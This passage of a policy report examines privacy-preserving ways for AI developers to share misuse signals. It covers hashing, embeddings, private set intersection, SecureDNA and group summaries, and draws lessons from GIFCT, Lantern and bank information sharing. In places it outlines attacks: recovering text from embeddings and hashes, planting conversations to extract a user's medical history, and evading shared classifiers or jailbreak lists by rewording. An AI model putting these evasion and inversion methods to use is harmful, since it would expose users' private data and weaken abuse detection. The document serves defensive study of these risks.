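A hash also doesn't protect a text that someone can guess, because they can hash their guesses until one matches. In 2024, staff at the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, warned companies not to treat hashed personal data as anonymous, noting that a computer can recover a hashed Social Security number in seconds. They also cited BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent Facebook hashed email addresses. According to the agency's complaint, BetterHelp knew that Facebook would undo the hashing, and Facebook used the information to target ads at people who had sought counselling.

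A and B would do something similar for a better purpose, hashing their own customers' addresses and looking for matches in C's list. Any company that already has a customer's address can therefore identify that customer from the hashed address as well as from the readable one.

Most prompts are harder to guess than email addresses, but a snooper may know a prompt's template. If the template is "Should I tell [name] that I have [illness]?", trying 10,000 names with 1,000 illnesses requires 10 million hashes, which an ordinary computer can compute in a few seconds.

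### Similarity hashes

To find near-copies, a program can break each text into small overlapping pieces, known as shingles, and count how many pieces two texts share. Suppose the scammers make these two requests:

- "Write a message asking her for money for surgery"
- "Write a message asking him for money for customs"

If the pieces are pairs of neighbouring words, the surgery request contains *write a*, *a message*, *message asking*, *asking her*, *her for*, *for money*, *money for* and *for surgery*. The customs request contains five of the same pairs, plus *asking him*, *him for* and *for customs*, so the two requests combined have 11 distinct pairs. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared pieces divided by the number of distinct pieces, which here is 5/11, or about 0.45.

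The companies have to choose how similar two texts must be to count as a match. The table compares three requests with the one about surgery.

| Request | Who sent it | Shared pairs | Different pairs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a message asking him for money for customs" | The scammers | 5 | 11 | 0.45 |
| "Write a message asking them for money for surgery" | A patient's family, appealing to relatives | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
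| "Help me tell her I need cash for an operation" | The scammers | 0 | 17 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.4 would catch both the scammers' customs request and the family's appeal. A threshold of 0.5 would miss the customs request but still catch the appeal, and at 0.7 nothing would match. No useful threshold would catch the request about an operation, because it shares no word pair with the original even though it means the same thing.

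Short texts are the hardest to match. If the scammers used a 200-word template and changed one name in the middle, only two of its 199 word pairs would change and the similarity would be about 0.98. The companies could then set the threshold at 0.9, which few unrelated texts would reach. Similarity hashing therefore suits the long instructions that an organised group reuses much better than it suits one person's questions.

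MinHash is a way to estimate the similarity without exchanging the texts:

1. C uses a hash function to give each word pair in its text a number, and keeps only the smallest number.
2. It repeats this with 100 different hash functions, which gives it a list of 100 numbers.
3. B does the same with its own text and the same 100 functions.
4. The companies count the positions in which their lists agree.

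This works because each of the 11 different pairs in the example is equally likely to receive the smallest number. The two texts have the same smallest number only if that number belongs to one of the five pairs they share, so the lists should match in about 45 of the 100 positions.

SimHash is more compact. It turns each word pair into a row of, say, 64 ones and zeros, then keeps the most common value in each position to produce one row for the whole text. Similar texts get rows that differ in only a few places. Both methods require little enough computation to run on every prompt.

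MinHash's lists of numbers reveal more about a conversation than they appear to. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million word pairs, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try every pair with all 100 functions in about ten seconds. For a short request, this would reveal nearly every word pair, and a snooper could then join the pairs that share a word. A row of 64 digits is too short to hold much text, but a snooper could still use it to check a guess.

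### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often around a thousand, that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so embeddings catch more rewording than word pairs do. A program could use them to recognise that the request about an operation resembles the one about surgery. But the family's appeal would probably also match, because its meaning is similar too and embeddings can't distinguish a true story from a false one.

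Embeddings are also cheap. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of embedding 5 million short documents at $35. Its main finding was that embeddings hide the original text poorly. The researchers' program guesses the text, embeds its guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the guess, up to 50 times. It exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages. It also recovered 89% of the full names in short extracts of clinical notes, where other researchers had inserted fake patient names. Longer texts were much harder to recover. With another embedding model and passages of about 81 tokens, the program recovered only 8% exactly.

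The attack still works on current commercial models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried it on requests of 60 to 80 characters. From one OpenAI model's embeddings, they recovered 24.5% of general requests and 47.4% of health-related ones word for word, ignoring capitalization. They think stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health questions easier to recover. These rates are lower than the 92% from 2023, but this doesn't show that embeddings have become safer, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and used a simpler search.

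Both attacks require access to the model that produced the embeddings. Keeping its identity secret would offer limited protection, because Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found a way to translate an unknown model's embeddings into those of a known one, without any text embedded by both models. An attacker can then apply existing recovery tools. In a test on 50 emails, they extracted some information, such as names, dates and lunch orders, from up to 80% of the emails for some pairs of models. The recovered texts were rough, and a language model judged whether they revealed anything. Translation worked well with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model and badly with 10,000, so a busy shared database would soon be large enough to attack. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that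 recovers the main meaning of a text without first training a program for each embedding model.

Adding random noise to the embeddings may make the text harder to recover. In a test by Morris and colleagues, a little noise reduced the recovered text's quality score to 13% of its original value and made searches only about 2% worse. But the attack in that test was not adapted to the noise.

Image hashes can also reveal more than platforms expected. Microsoft initially claimed that nobody could turn hashes from PhotoDNA, its widely used tool for recognising abuse images, back into the originals, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) trained a program on 1,000 celebrity photographs and their hashes,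 which took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. Given only a new hash, the program produced a face with much of the right hair, face shape and background. It did this for PhotoDNA and three other perceptual hashes.

The pictures were approximate, and the researchers' similarity scores are hard to interpret because two unrelated rows of ones and zeros agree in about half their positions by chance. The scores for PDQ, Meta's perceptual hash, averaged 60%. Even so, a hash of an intimate picture should not reveal anything about the person in it. Hawkes and colleagues conclude that companies should protect these hashes almost as carefully as the pictures, and the evidence on embeddings supports the same rule for conversations.

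### Private set intersection

With private set intersection, two companies can find the entries that both their lists contain without showing each other the rest. One common version resembles a box with two padlocks, which the owners can close in either order. Suppose B wants to know which of its customers are on C's list of banned scammers:

1. B turns each customer's email address into a large number *h*, raises it to a secret power *b* and sends the result, *h^b*, to C.
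2. C raises each result to its own secret power *c* and returns the new numbers in the same order.
3. C also raises each address on its banned list to the power *c* and sends these numbers to B in random order. B raises them to the power *b*.
4. B looks for numbers that appear in both sets. Since (*h^b*)^*c* equals (*h^c*)^*b*, an address on both lists produces the same number in both.

The companies keep only the remainders after dividing by a huge prime number, which makes the powers practically impossible to undo. B learns which of its own customers are on C's list, and C learns only how many addresses B submitted. B can't test guesses in private, as it could with ordinary hashes, because it doesn't know *c*.

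But B could add the address of a journalist or a job applicant to its list and find out whether C had banned that person. C could limit how many addresses B may submit, and an auditor could check that they all belong to customers. The method also can't show whether C was right to ban anyone.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to use private set intersection to check pictures that people uploaded to iCloud for known abuse images. Hawkes and colleagues recount that critics worried a government could pressure Apple or the organisation supplying the hashes to add other material, and that Apple eventually dropped the plan. Douek and Llansó made a similar complaint about GIFCT's database, and cryptography that hid entries from the members as well would make such a database even less open.

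Private set intersection takes more computation than comparing hashes. If one processor core could disguise 10,000 addresses a second, B would need nearly three hours for 100 million, and C would need as long again. A large company could easily do this once a week, though not for every message. Hawkes and colleagues warn that standard versions become a serious burden with billions of entries, but versions that need less computation exist for comparing a short list with a long one.

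### How SecureDNA checks orders against a hidden list

SecureDNA, a free screening service launched in late 2022, uses a related method. Companies that make DNA to order can use it to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus or toxin. The order may be a trade secret, and a public list of newly discovered hazards could help someone build one, so the service has to keep both hidden. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how it does this:

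1. The DNA maker's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to a key server.
3. The key server applies a secret key to the disguised piece and returns the result.
4. The software removes its random number. What remains is a hash that nobody could have computed without the key.
5. The software sends this hash to a database, which compares it with the hashes of known hazards and reports any match.

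Cryptographers call this an oblivious function because the key server does its part without being able to read the input. The server can limit the number of requests, so nobody can try millions of guesses. SecureDNA also divides the key among several servers. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can do the calculation, but a hacker who breaks into two learns nothing about the key.

AI developers could check email addresses, payment cards or exact prompts in this way. C would add the scammers' addresses to the database, and B would look up its customers with the help of the key servers. Unlike a member of a plain hash database, B could not download a copy and guess at the entries on its own.

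Baum and colleagues report that a prototype of the DNA service could screen 10 billion base pairs (the letters of DNA) a year for about $8,000. It checks a typical order in less time than most web pages take to load. In a trial on more than 150,000 pieces of DNA that customers had ordered, the system would have flagged fewer than 1% and refused 0.41%. Every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched.

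SecureDNA can also catch some altered sequences, although it compares only exact hashes. Biologists predict which mutations would leave a hazardous sequence functional, and the service hashes those variants in advance. Developers could try this with jailbreaks, since a language model can write 1,000 variations on one example, as one did for Peng and colleagues. But there are practically unlimited ways to reword a request, so the list can't cover them all, and an attacker needs only one wording that it misses.

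The list could leak even if the mathematics protecting it is sound. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that SecureDNA's database and key servers could not verify who was contacting them. If a DNA maker connected to a corrupted server, an attacker could pose as that maker and get around the limits on guessing without breaking the cryptography. SecureDNA fixed this in a later version. A system for AI developers would need the same kind of outside inspection, and would be a more attractive target if it held information about people.

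### Why approximate matching is harder

Private set intersection and SecureDNA's method both match only identical entries. They disguise entries in a way designed to remove any resemblance, so two prompts that differ by one word look as unrelated as any other two. To find near matches, the companies have to measure how similar the entries are while keeping them hidden, which takes far more computation.

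Researchers call this fuzzy private set intersection, and it is improving quickly. In its main tests, *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) compares lists of up to 65,536 entries, each described by 4, 8 or 16 numbers, but the embeddings that Elaasar and Lopes tested each contain 768 to 1,536 numbers. According to *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026), the work in some earlier methods doubled with each additional number. At that rate, 16 numbers would multiply the work by 65,536, and 768 numbers would multiply it by a figure 232 digits long. That paper's new method can avoid this growth, but only under a strong assumption about how the entries in each list are spread out, which a list full of variations on one prompt might not satisfy.

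For prompts, combining MinHash with exact matching would take less computation. C could divide its 100 MinHash numbers into 10 groups of 10 and treat each group as one entry in a private set intersection. Two texts match if at least one group is identical. If their similarity is *s*, the probability of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*^10)^10. A 200-word template with one changed name, at 0.98, would match almost every time, and the family's appeal for surgery money, at 0.60, would match about 6% of the time. With 20 groups of five, the appeal would match about 80% of the time, so the companies would have to choose the number and size of the groups carefully. The method would still miss paraphrases.

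Behaviour signals may suit fuzzy matching better than prompts. C could describe the scam group with eight numbers, including how many accounts it opened, over how many days, when its shift starts and how many requests it sends per hour. Eight numbers is within the range researchers have tested, and a list of a few thousand suspicious clusters would be short.

### Sharing a classifier or invented examples

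Developers could also share something derived from their records, such as a classifier, instead of matching individual records. C could train a classifier on the scammers' requests and give it to B to run on its own service. B's conversations would never leave B, and the classifier could recognise new wordings of the requests.

A classifier may still retain traces of the conversations that C used to train it, especially unusual phrases that appeared many times. C could reduce this risk by removing personal details before training. Anyone who stole a shared classifier could also practise evading it in private. B might have to adapt the classifier, since one trained on payment requests may perform badly on translations.

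Invented examples are safer if C's staff write a general description of the scam and a language model produces examples from that alone. Personal details can then appear in the examples only if they were in the description. Examples based on real conversations would be more realistic, but the model might copy a real person's illness or home town. C would have to check for such details, and a search for copied names would not catch a distinctive life story. Sangfor's system suggests that training a classifier on such examples needs little staff time.

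Either way, B would still have to work out for itself which of its customers are C's scammers.

### Releasing summaries of large groups

A developer can publish what many users are doing without releasing any single conversation. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this:

1. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
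3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group.
5. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information.

In one example, analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81. Anthropic used the tool to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, and banned them. But Clio's minimum group size also hides small campaigns. If the minimum were 50 accounts, the invented scam group's 30 accounts would not appear unless other people made similar requests.

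Anthropic has since let outsiders use the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations and saw only the summaries. Anthropic gave them most of the categories that described misuse but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Other developers would want those descriptions, so a version for them would need a confidential channel. The pilot was also slow and took a lot of staff time, partly because people checked every summary before release.

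Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute in *CLIOPATRA* that this audit is conclusive. They ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real chats from a public collection. By planting conversations that Clio would group with a target's, they extracted the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. A minimum group size gives little protection if one attacker controls nearly everyone else in the group. The attack worked less often when Clio analysed more conversations.

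Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know in advance which questions or weeks a study would cover. This defence is reasonable for an occasional study but would be weaker for a permanent exchange between developers, where an attacker could assume that the software was always running and checking for the same kinds of misuse.

Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee. It adds enough randomness that including or excluding one conversation barely changes the probability of any result. In the simplest version, adding or removing a conversation can multiply that probability by at most *e^ε*, which is about 1.11 when *ε* is 0.1. A smaller *ε* means more privacy. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool like Clio with this kind of guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026)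 describes Google's later use of it on real requests for images.

If the guarantee covers one conversation at a time, it protects frequent users less. Thirty conversations could multiply the probability by up to *e*^3, or about 20. The randomness also tends to hide rare events, so the method is better for reporting large trends than for warning about a few dangerous people.

### What "anonymised" can honestly mean

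The FTC's staff consider data anonymous only if nobody can ever connect it to a person. Anthropic tests its published summaries against three criteria from draft European guidelines: whether anyone can single out one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. These criteria are a useful check on what a company promises its users, though whether a hash legally counts as personal data is a separate question.

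A successful match on an account can't be anonymous to B by any of these standards, because its purpose is to tell B which customer to investigate. Cryptography can protect the customers who don't match. In the scam case, C could give B invented examples of the requests and privately compare email addresses with B, so B wouldn't need a readable copy of C's list.

| Method | Technique signals | Content signals | Behaviour signals | Account signals | What "anonymised" can honestly mean |
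|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Little use | Exact copies | Identical network addresses | Reused emails and cards | Unreadable at a glance, but anyone who guesses an entry can confirm it |
| Similarity hash | Reused jailbreak text | Long templates with small changes | Little use | Little use | The same, and a snooper may be able to rebuild short texts |
| Embedding | Examples with a similar meaning | Paraphrases, including innocent ones | Little use | Little use | Nothing: companies should protect it like the original text |
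| Private set intersection or oblivious function | Little use | Exact copies, or long templates when combined with MinHash | Network addresses; simple patterns with fuzzy matching | Reused emails and cards | Entries that don't match stay hidden, but a match identifies a customer to the company checking its list |
| Shared classifier | New versions of a known method | Similar requests | Patterns like those in its training data | None | No list of users changes hands, but traces of training conversations may remain |
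| Invented examples | New versions of a known method | Similar requests, not a particular text | Simulated patterns | None | Anonymous if the description behind them contains nothing personal; less certain if they come from real conversations |
| Summaries of large groups | Common methods | Broad topics | Large campaigns | None | Nobody should stand out, but without differential privacy there is no formal guarantee |

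## What the terrorism and child-abuse databases have achieved

Cryptography can hide a shared list, but the companies using the list still have to agree on what belongs on it, check the entries and decide what to do about a match. Online platforms have done this for years, which leaves little doubt that competitors can keep such a scheme running. Their experience provides less evidence about how often the entries are right and how much harm the sharing prevents.

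### Child-abuse images

PhotoDNA dates from 2009, and child-abuse images are still the easiest material for companies to match. They are illegal almost everywhere, so a company that finds a match rarely has to consider context. Because they also stay illegal, a ten-year-old hash remains useful as long as people keep sharing the picture.

People also check the entries. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *All-time hash data*, its assessors look at and grade every abuse image and video that its analysts find, and a separate team reviews the grades. In 2025 the foundation assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 contained or led to child-abuse material. The rest, about three in ten, were false alarms or could not be confirmed. The foundation added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list that year. A company that uses the list benefits from these checks without its own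 staff having to look at each picture first.

Identifying terrorist material depends more on context than identifying child-abuse material does. The same video of a killing may be propaganda when one account posts it and evidence of a war crime when another does. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* links this dependence on context to the comparatively small size of terrorist databases. GIFCT's database covers about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. The Internet Watch Foundation added more than three-quarters of that number to its list of child-abuse material in a single year.

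### How GIFCT's database widened

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017 and used it to develop the database they had announced the year before. Members label each hash they add and may only add hashes of material that fits GIFCT's rules. When another company finds a match, it decides for itself what to do. GIFCT can also add hashes, but it doesn't store its members' original material or user data.

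The founders needed a definition of terrorism that all could accept, so they included only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which excluded manifestos by far-right attackers. As GIFCT (2021) acknowledged, nearly every hash therefore came from al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State or another group the UN had designated.

The rule did not cover the video that the Christchurch killer livestreamed, because he belonged to no listed group, so GIFCT had to create a separate label for it. GIFCT has since let members add recordings that attackers make of their own violence. After a review in 2021, it also began accepting attackers' manifestos, PDF propaganda and the URLs of pages hosting such material. GIFCT presents these changes partly as a way to reduce the field's bias towards Islamist extremism. Critics had warned that shared lists tend to widen, and this one did, but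 the original list was also badly skewed.

Christchurch also led to an emergency procedure, which GIFCT had used 35 times by the end of 2025, including 14 that year. Since September 2025 the procedure has had three forms. In the first, members share hashes of an attacker's own recordings, which requires a formal decision by GIFCT's Operating Board. According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats on this board, and up to two other members are elected each year. In the second, companies help one another when an attacker made no recording but had a significant presence online. The third is for confused or drawn-out events.

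GIFCT used the second form once in 2025, after an attack in Evergreen, Colorado. AI developers could do something similar if an attacker turned out to have used several chatbots. They would know whom they were looking for and so avoid most of the false positives that a list of worrying users would produce. But they would be too late to prevent the attack, and could only help find accomplices or discourage imitators.

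### What GIFCT's figures leave open

By the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, or roughly six for each distinct item, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). One item can need several hashes because people alter copies and companies use different kinds of hash. The number of hashes grew by about 123,500 during the year while the number of distinct items barely changed, so most of the growth probably came from new versions of material that members already knew about.

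Members label most hashes by the kind of behaviour involved. About three-quarters of these labels are for glorifying terrorist acts, and only 2% are for imminent and credible threats. Reasonable people may disagree about what counts as glorification, since a company has to distinguish praise from reporting, mourning or satire.

GIFCT publishes the number of hashes and their labels, but not how many matches they produce or how many posts companies remove as a result, so the published totals don't show how useful the database is to members.

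There is also little evidence of accuracy. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but they had done so for only about 2% of hashes by the end of 2025, the same share as a year earlier. They nearly always agreed, but they had not chosen the entries at random, since a company is more likely to comment on material it has come across. Members may also have reviewed some of the other 98%, since they can check a match and remove the video without telling anyone.

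In 2024 researchers from START, an American terrorism research centre, led a review of the scheme with GIFCT's members and experts from six government and civil society organisations. They examined the rules for inclusion in the database, how members use it and how well it works, according to GIFCT (2025). They made recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT (2025) said it would carry out during 2025.

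Checking individual entries is much harder. A hash doesn't show an auditor what the original was, and GIFCT has no copy to compare it with. The auditor would have to ask the company that added the entry, which may have deleted the original because privacy law limits how long the company can keep it. A company that deletes an original may withdraw the hash but doesn't have to, so the database can contain entries that nobody can check.

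AI developers could avoid this by deleting each shared entry when the conversation behind it expires. The entry would then be open to challenge for as long as it existed. But developers would lose some useful signals early unless they kept flagged conversations for longer, which would create a privacy problem.

### Who takes part in GIFCT

GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Seven joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic. X, formerly Twitter, left to concentrate on its own safety work. Members must publish regular transparency reports, let users appeal and publicly commit to human rights. GIFCT helps applicants meet these conditions, and three companies produced their first transparency reports in 2025 while working with it.

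The membership conditions probably improve the companies that apply, but they can't make unwilling companies join. GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024* (2025) criticises the membership because many members are subsidiaries of other companies and the newest ones had little terrorist material on their services. It acknowledges that many riskier platforms may not want to join. TikTok and Roblox have since joined, making the membership more varied, but X, a founding member, has left.

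Anthropic's membership does not mean that GIFCT handles signals about conversations with Claude. GIFCT names 23 services and companies that have connected to its database or are doing so, and Anthropic is not among them. The list does include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also build AI models. But GIFCT says the connected members are concerned mainly with what users post, and its rules cover images, videos, PDFs and web addresses, with no obvious place for prompts. Anthropic can still benefit from GIFCT's warnings about attacks and its research on extremist groups.

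GIFCT may move closer to what AI developers would need. It planned a group for 2026 to consider other kinds of signal, including ways to follow users between platforms. Participants in a discussion that produced the Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) saw the industry moving quickly from hashes to usernames and other identifiers, and warned that this makes it easier to misidentify someone. One participant still thought refusing to share would probably do more damage to human rights, especially children's.

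### How Lantern works

Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in August 2023 after a two-year pilot, already shares identifiers. In the pilot, the file-storage company MEGA gave Meta links to confirmed child-abuse material. Meta investigated activity connected with the links and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts.

To join, a company must have enough trained staff to review signals by hand, according to the Tech Coalition's *Transparency Report 2023*. It also needs a clear ban on child exploitation, a working appeals process, a way to report crimes and a public privacy policy that explains when it may share information for safety. If the Tech Coalition approves the application, the company signs a legal agreement with the other members. Sharing then works as follows:

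1. A company finds child exploitation on its service, acts against it and reports any crime to the authorities.
2. A member of staff checks the information and uploads a signal with at least one tag from a common list, such as "grooming" or "sextortion". The company also records how serious the violation is.
3. Another company searches its own service for the signal.
4. Its staff review whatever they find, and act only if it breaks that company's own rules.
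5. The second company can report the result to Lantern.

Members may share a signal through Lantern only if the law and their privacy policy permit it and the signal is necessary and proportionate. They may not use Lantern to close accounts automatically. They complete annual training and a compliance survey, and one of the 26 companies enrolled in 2024 had to leave because it could not meet the requirements. The survey can show whether a company has the right procedures, but it is weak evidence of whether a busy reviewer made their own judgment in a particular case.

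The Tech Coalition has tightened the rules for especially sensitive signals. If an offender is a child, the sender must take extra care to confirm that sharing is justified and passes the signal only to the company directly concerned. Members can also restrict other signals to chosen recipients. AI developers could do the same. In the invented scam case, C has no reason to send a customer's email address to ten companies if its evidence points only to A and B.

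Some dangers that BSR foresaw before the launch have begun to appear. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* states, in its section on government access, that three members told the coalition in 2024 that they had received requests for information related to Lantern. It does not say who made the requests or what the companies handed over. The Tech Coalition's policy is to refuse government requests whenever possible and otherwise to disclose as little as the law allows.

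### A network that one company could not see

In a case from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, police asked Meta for information about an investigation into the production and distribution of child-abuse material. Meta found a man sharing such material, and also found attempts to arrange meetings with children in exchange for money, goods or services. It reported the case and sent signals through Lantern.

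Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find 18 connected accounts. It closed them, banned the users and reported the activity. Microsoft found several Xbox accounts linked to the case and acted against them. The police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests.

Block already had the payment records, but without Meta's explanation it would have struggled to recognise what the payments were for. Developer A is in a similar position with the scammers' character sketches. The case is good evidence that a signal can help a company understand records that look harmless. It is weaker evidence of how Lantern usually performs, because the Tech Coalition chose which cases to publish and this one began with a police inquiry. The police also credited Meta's information in general, so the arrests might have happened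 without Lantern.

### Three years of Lantern's numbers

Lantern has published results since its first year. The totals for 2023 include the pilot.

| | To the end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled at the end of the year | 12 | 26 | 31 |
| Signals shared | 768,044 | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Pieces of account information among them | 154,748 | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Accounts acted against | 30,989 | 102,082 | About 31,500 |
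| Companies that reported results | Several | 10 | 26 |

The signals Lantern shared in 2025 consisted of 574,702 web addresses, 369,230 hashes (fingerprints of files), 32,729 keywords and AI prompts, and 6,941 pieces of account information. Less than 1% of them directly identified an account, although people often cite Lantern as an example when they propose sharing information about users.

Members shared over three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024, yet reported action against 69% fewer accounts. The simplest explanation is that they shared 87% less account information. The Tech Coalition wants to reverse that decline and is asking members to send several pieces of information about each offender, so that recipients have a better chance of finding a match. It also wants newer signals, because old ones often lead to activity the recipient has already dealt with.

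Dividing the number of actions in a year by that year's signals doesn't give a success rate. In 2025 members acted against more than four accounts for every piece of account information they shared. One link can lead to many accounts, as it did for Meta in the pilot, and companies also search old signals. A new member that did this in 2024 found users who were discussing the sexual abuse of their own children.

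A change at one large company could also have caused much of the fall. The Tech Coalition publishes only combined totals, so an outsider can't tell whether the 102,082 accounts in 2024 came from ten companies in similar numbers or almost entirely from one. Companies have also changed how they trace their actions back to signals.

The Tech Coalition calls its totals a minimum because members don't have to report results, and some have no good way to record them. A company might receive a username in March, open an investigation and close a dozen accounts in June without noting where the username came from. Members have reported most results through an annual survey, which makes such omissions likely. The Tech Coalition planned to collect results throughout the year, starting in 2026.

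The totals give a minimum number of actions, but they don't show how many were correct or how many a company would soon have taken anyway. Members removed 44,210 signals from Lantern in 2025, some because they had expired and others because a company had changed its mind. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of a removed signal, which protects the people concerned but prevents anyone from counting the mistakes later.

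Participation was also uneven. Fifteen companies shared signals in 2025, up from eight, so about half of the members contributed none. Only five members had connected their own software to the database, while 22 used it through a web page and four had not finished setting up access. The web page may be adequate for an investigator with a serious case, but it would be too slow against distillation.

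The best evidence that account signals work comes from a small trial in 2024. Offenders on one platform kept opening new accounts, posting abuse material and telling others to contact them under particular usernames. The platform passed the confirmed usernames to a second company, which investigated them and acted against 73.5%. This rate is far more informative than the annual totals because it compares the results with the number of usernames shared. Most of the matches were probably sound, since the offenders had advertised these usernames themselves, though a high rate could also mean that the second company trusted the first too readily.

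The trial also suggests why a targeted exchange may work better than a common pool. The first company had reason to think the second could find these people. If it had sent the usernames to 30 companies, most would have had nothing to find, and a few might have had an innocent customer with the same name.

### What Lantern has done about AI

Lantern already accepts AI prompts, which makes it the closest precedent for a database of harmful conversations. But the Tech Coalition counts prompts together with keywords, so the 32,729 entries for 2025, up from 367 in 2024, could include thousands of prompts or only a few.

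Companies separately tagged 5,641 signals in 2025 as related to AI, up from 327 the year before. All were web addresses supplied by social media companies. They most commonly led to "nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude pictures. Lantern has therefore helped platforms find places where people misuse AI, but these signals did not come from AI developers examining their own users' conversations.

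When the Tech Coalition published the report on 28 April 2026, it was planning to launch a working group that year for members that offer AI services, so that they could agree on how to share and use signals. The group did not yet have any named members. It might work like Lantern's other working groups, in which investigators look at a sample of signals about one kind of harm, meet to discuss them and adjust what they send. One of these groups, on grooming in games, brings together gaming and livestreaming companies.

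In 2025 the Tech Coalition asked BSR to review signals about AI-generated abuse material, and BSR expected more of the offenders to be children. A 14-year-old who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate has done serious harm, but a warning about that child should not circulate in the same way as one about an adult who sells abuse material. Many teenagers use chatbots, so AI developers would face this problem sooner than most members, and the stricter rules for young offenders could become important for them.

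### How far the comparison holds for conversations

Platforms agreed most easily when they started with a narrow category. Child-abuse images had a legal definition, and GIFCT borrowed a list of terrorist groups from the UN. The rough equivalent for AI developers is requests for help with biological weapons, which all of the Frontier Model Forum's members want to prevent. Fraud is also illegal nearly everywhere, but a chatbot often sees only a legal part of the scheme. Companies have no existing list to borrow for angry or violent talk, so they would have to write their own.

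Lantern shows that companies can share definitions that are not legal ones. Its tags cover sexualised material about children that may not be criminal, and early grooming that is not yet sexual. Each tag has a definition, and members can propose revisions. This is a better model for chatbots than GIFCT's original list, although companies that can agree on what grooming means might still disagree about how to classify a murder story.

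Even a list of files can also be hard to keep up to date. In 2022 two men killed a tailor in Udaipur, India, and released a video. GIFCT's members have since added 119,764 hashes with the label for that attack. Conversations are much less stable than files, so a list of exact prompts will be even harder to keep up to date.

Human checking is easier for the sender to adopt than for the recipient. C's reviewers can read the scammers' requests as carefully as the Internet Watch Foundation's assessors examine a picture. But B can't confirm the finding from its own data, because it has only translations. During their trial, the banks and payment companies in Lantern also often needed more context before they could investigate. Signals were most helpful when they included the date and amount of a confirmed payment. So when C sends B an email address, it should include the reason for its suspicion,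 such as sixty requests that directed money to one bank account.

Much of what Lantern covers happens in private, as conversations with an AI do. When a groomer sends a child direct messages, companies share the groomer's username but not the messages. AI developers could likewise share a username without sharing the conversations. But a child or parent can report a groomer, whereas an AI developer usually has to rely solely on its own classifier and reviewers.

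People accept these intrusions because the harms are severe. Lantern's members may use it only to share signals about child exploitation, and the Tech Coalition has kept that limit while adding new tags and industries. Few people would object if developers used similar rules for someone trying to build a biological weapon, but the rules would be harder to justify for someone who breaks a company's terms by copying its model's answers. Developers don't need a new forum for sharing signals about child exploitation, because they can join Lantern. A developer that joins and catches a customer using its chatbot to groom children can warn the platforms where those children are.

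## What fraud and cyber-threat exchanges have achieved

Banking is the best guide to what might happen if AI developers shared account signals, because banks routinely tell one another which customers they suspect, while Lantern's members seldom share such signals. The rules vary widely by country. American banks may share a name on suspicion alone, British banks need evidence good enough to take to the police, and Singapore's banks must first find several warning signs. Dutch banks pooled their customers' transactions until they decided that a new EU law would not allow it.

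### Section 314(b) in the United States

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from being sued for sharing information if they meet certain conditions. This safe harbour also covers casinos, insurers, stockbrokers and other firms that must have anti-money-laundering programmes. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, runs the scheme.

A bank registers with FinCEN, checks that the other bank has registered too, and sends its question or warning directly. There is no central database, and only the banks involved see the information. The recipient may use it to investigate, to report a crime or, as McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* notes, to decide whether to open or keep an account.

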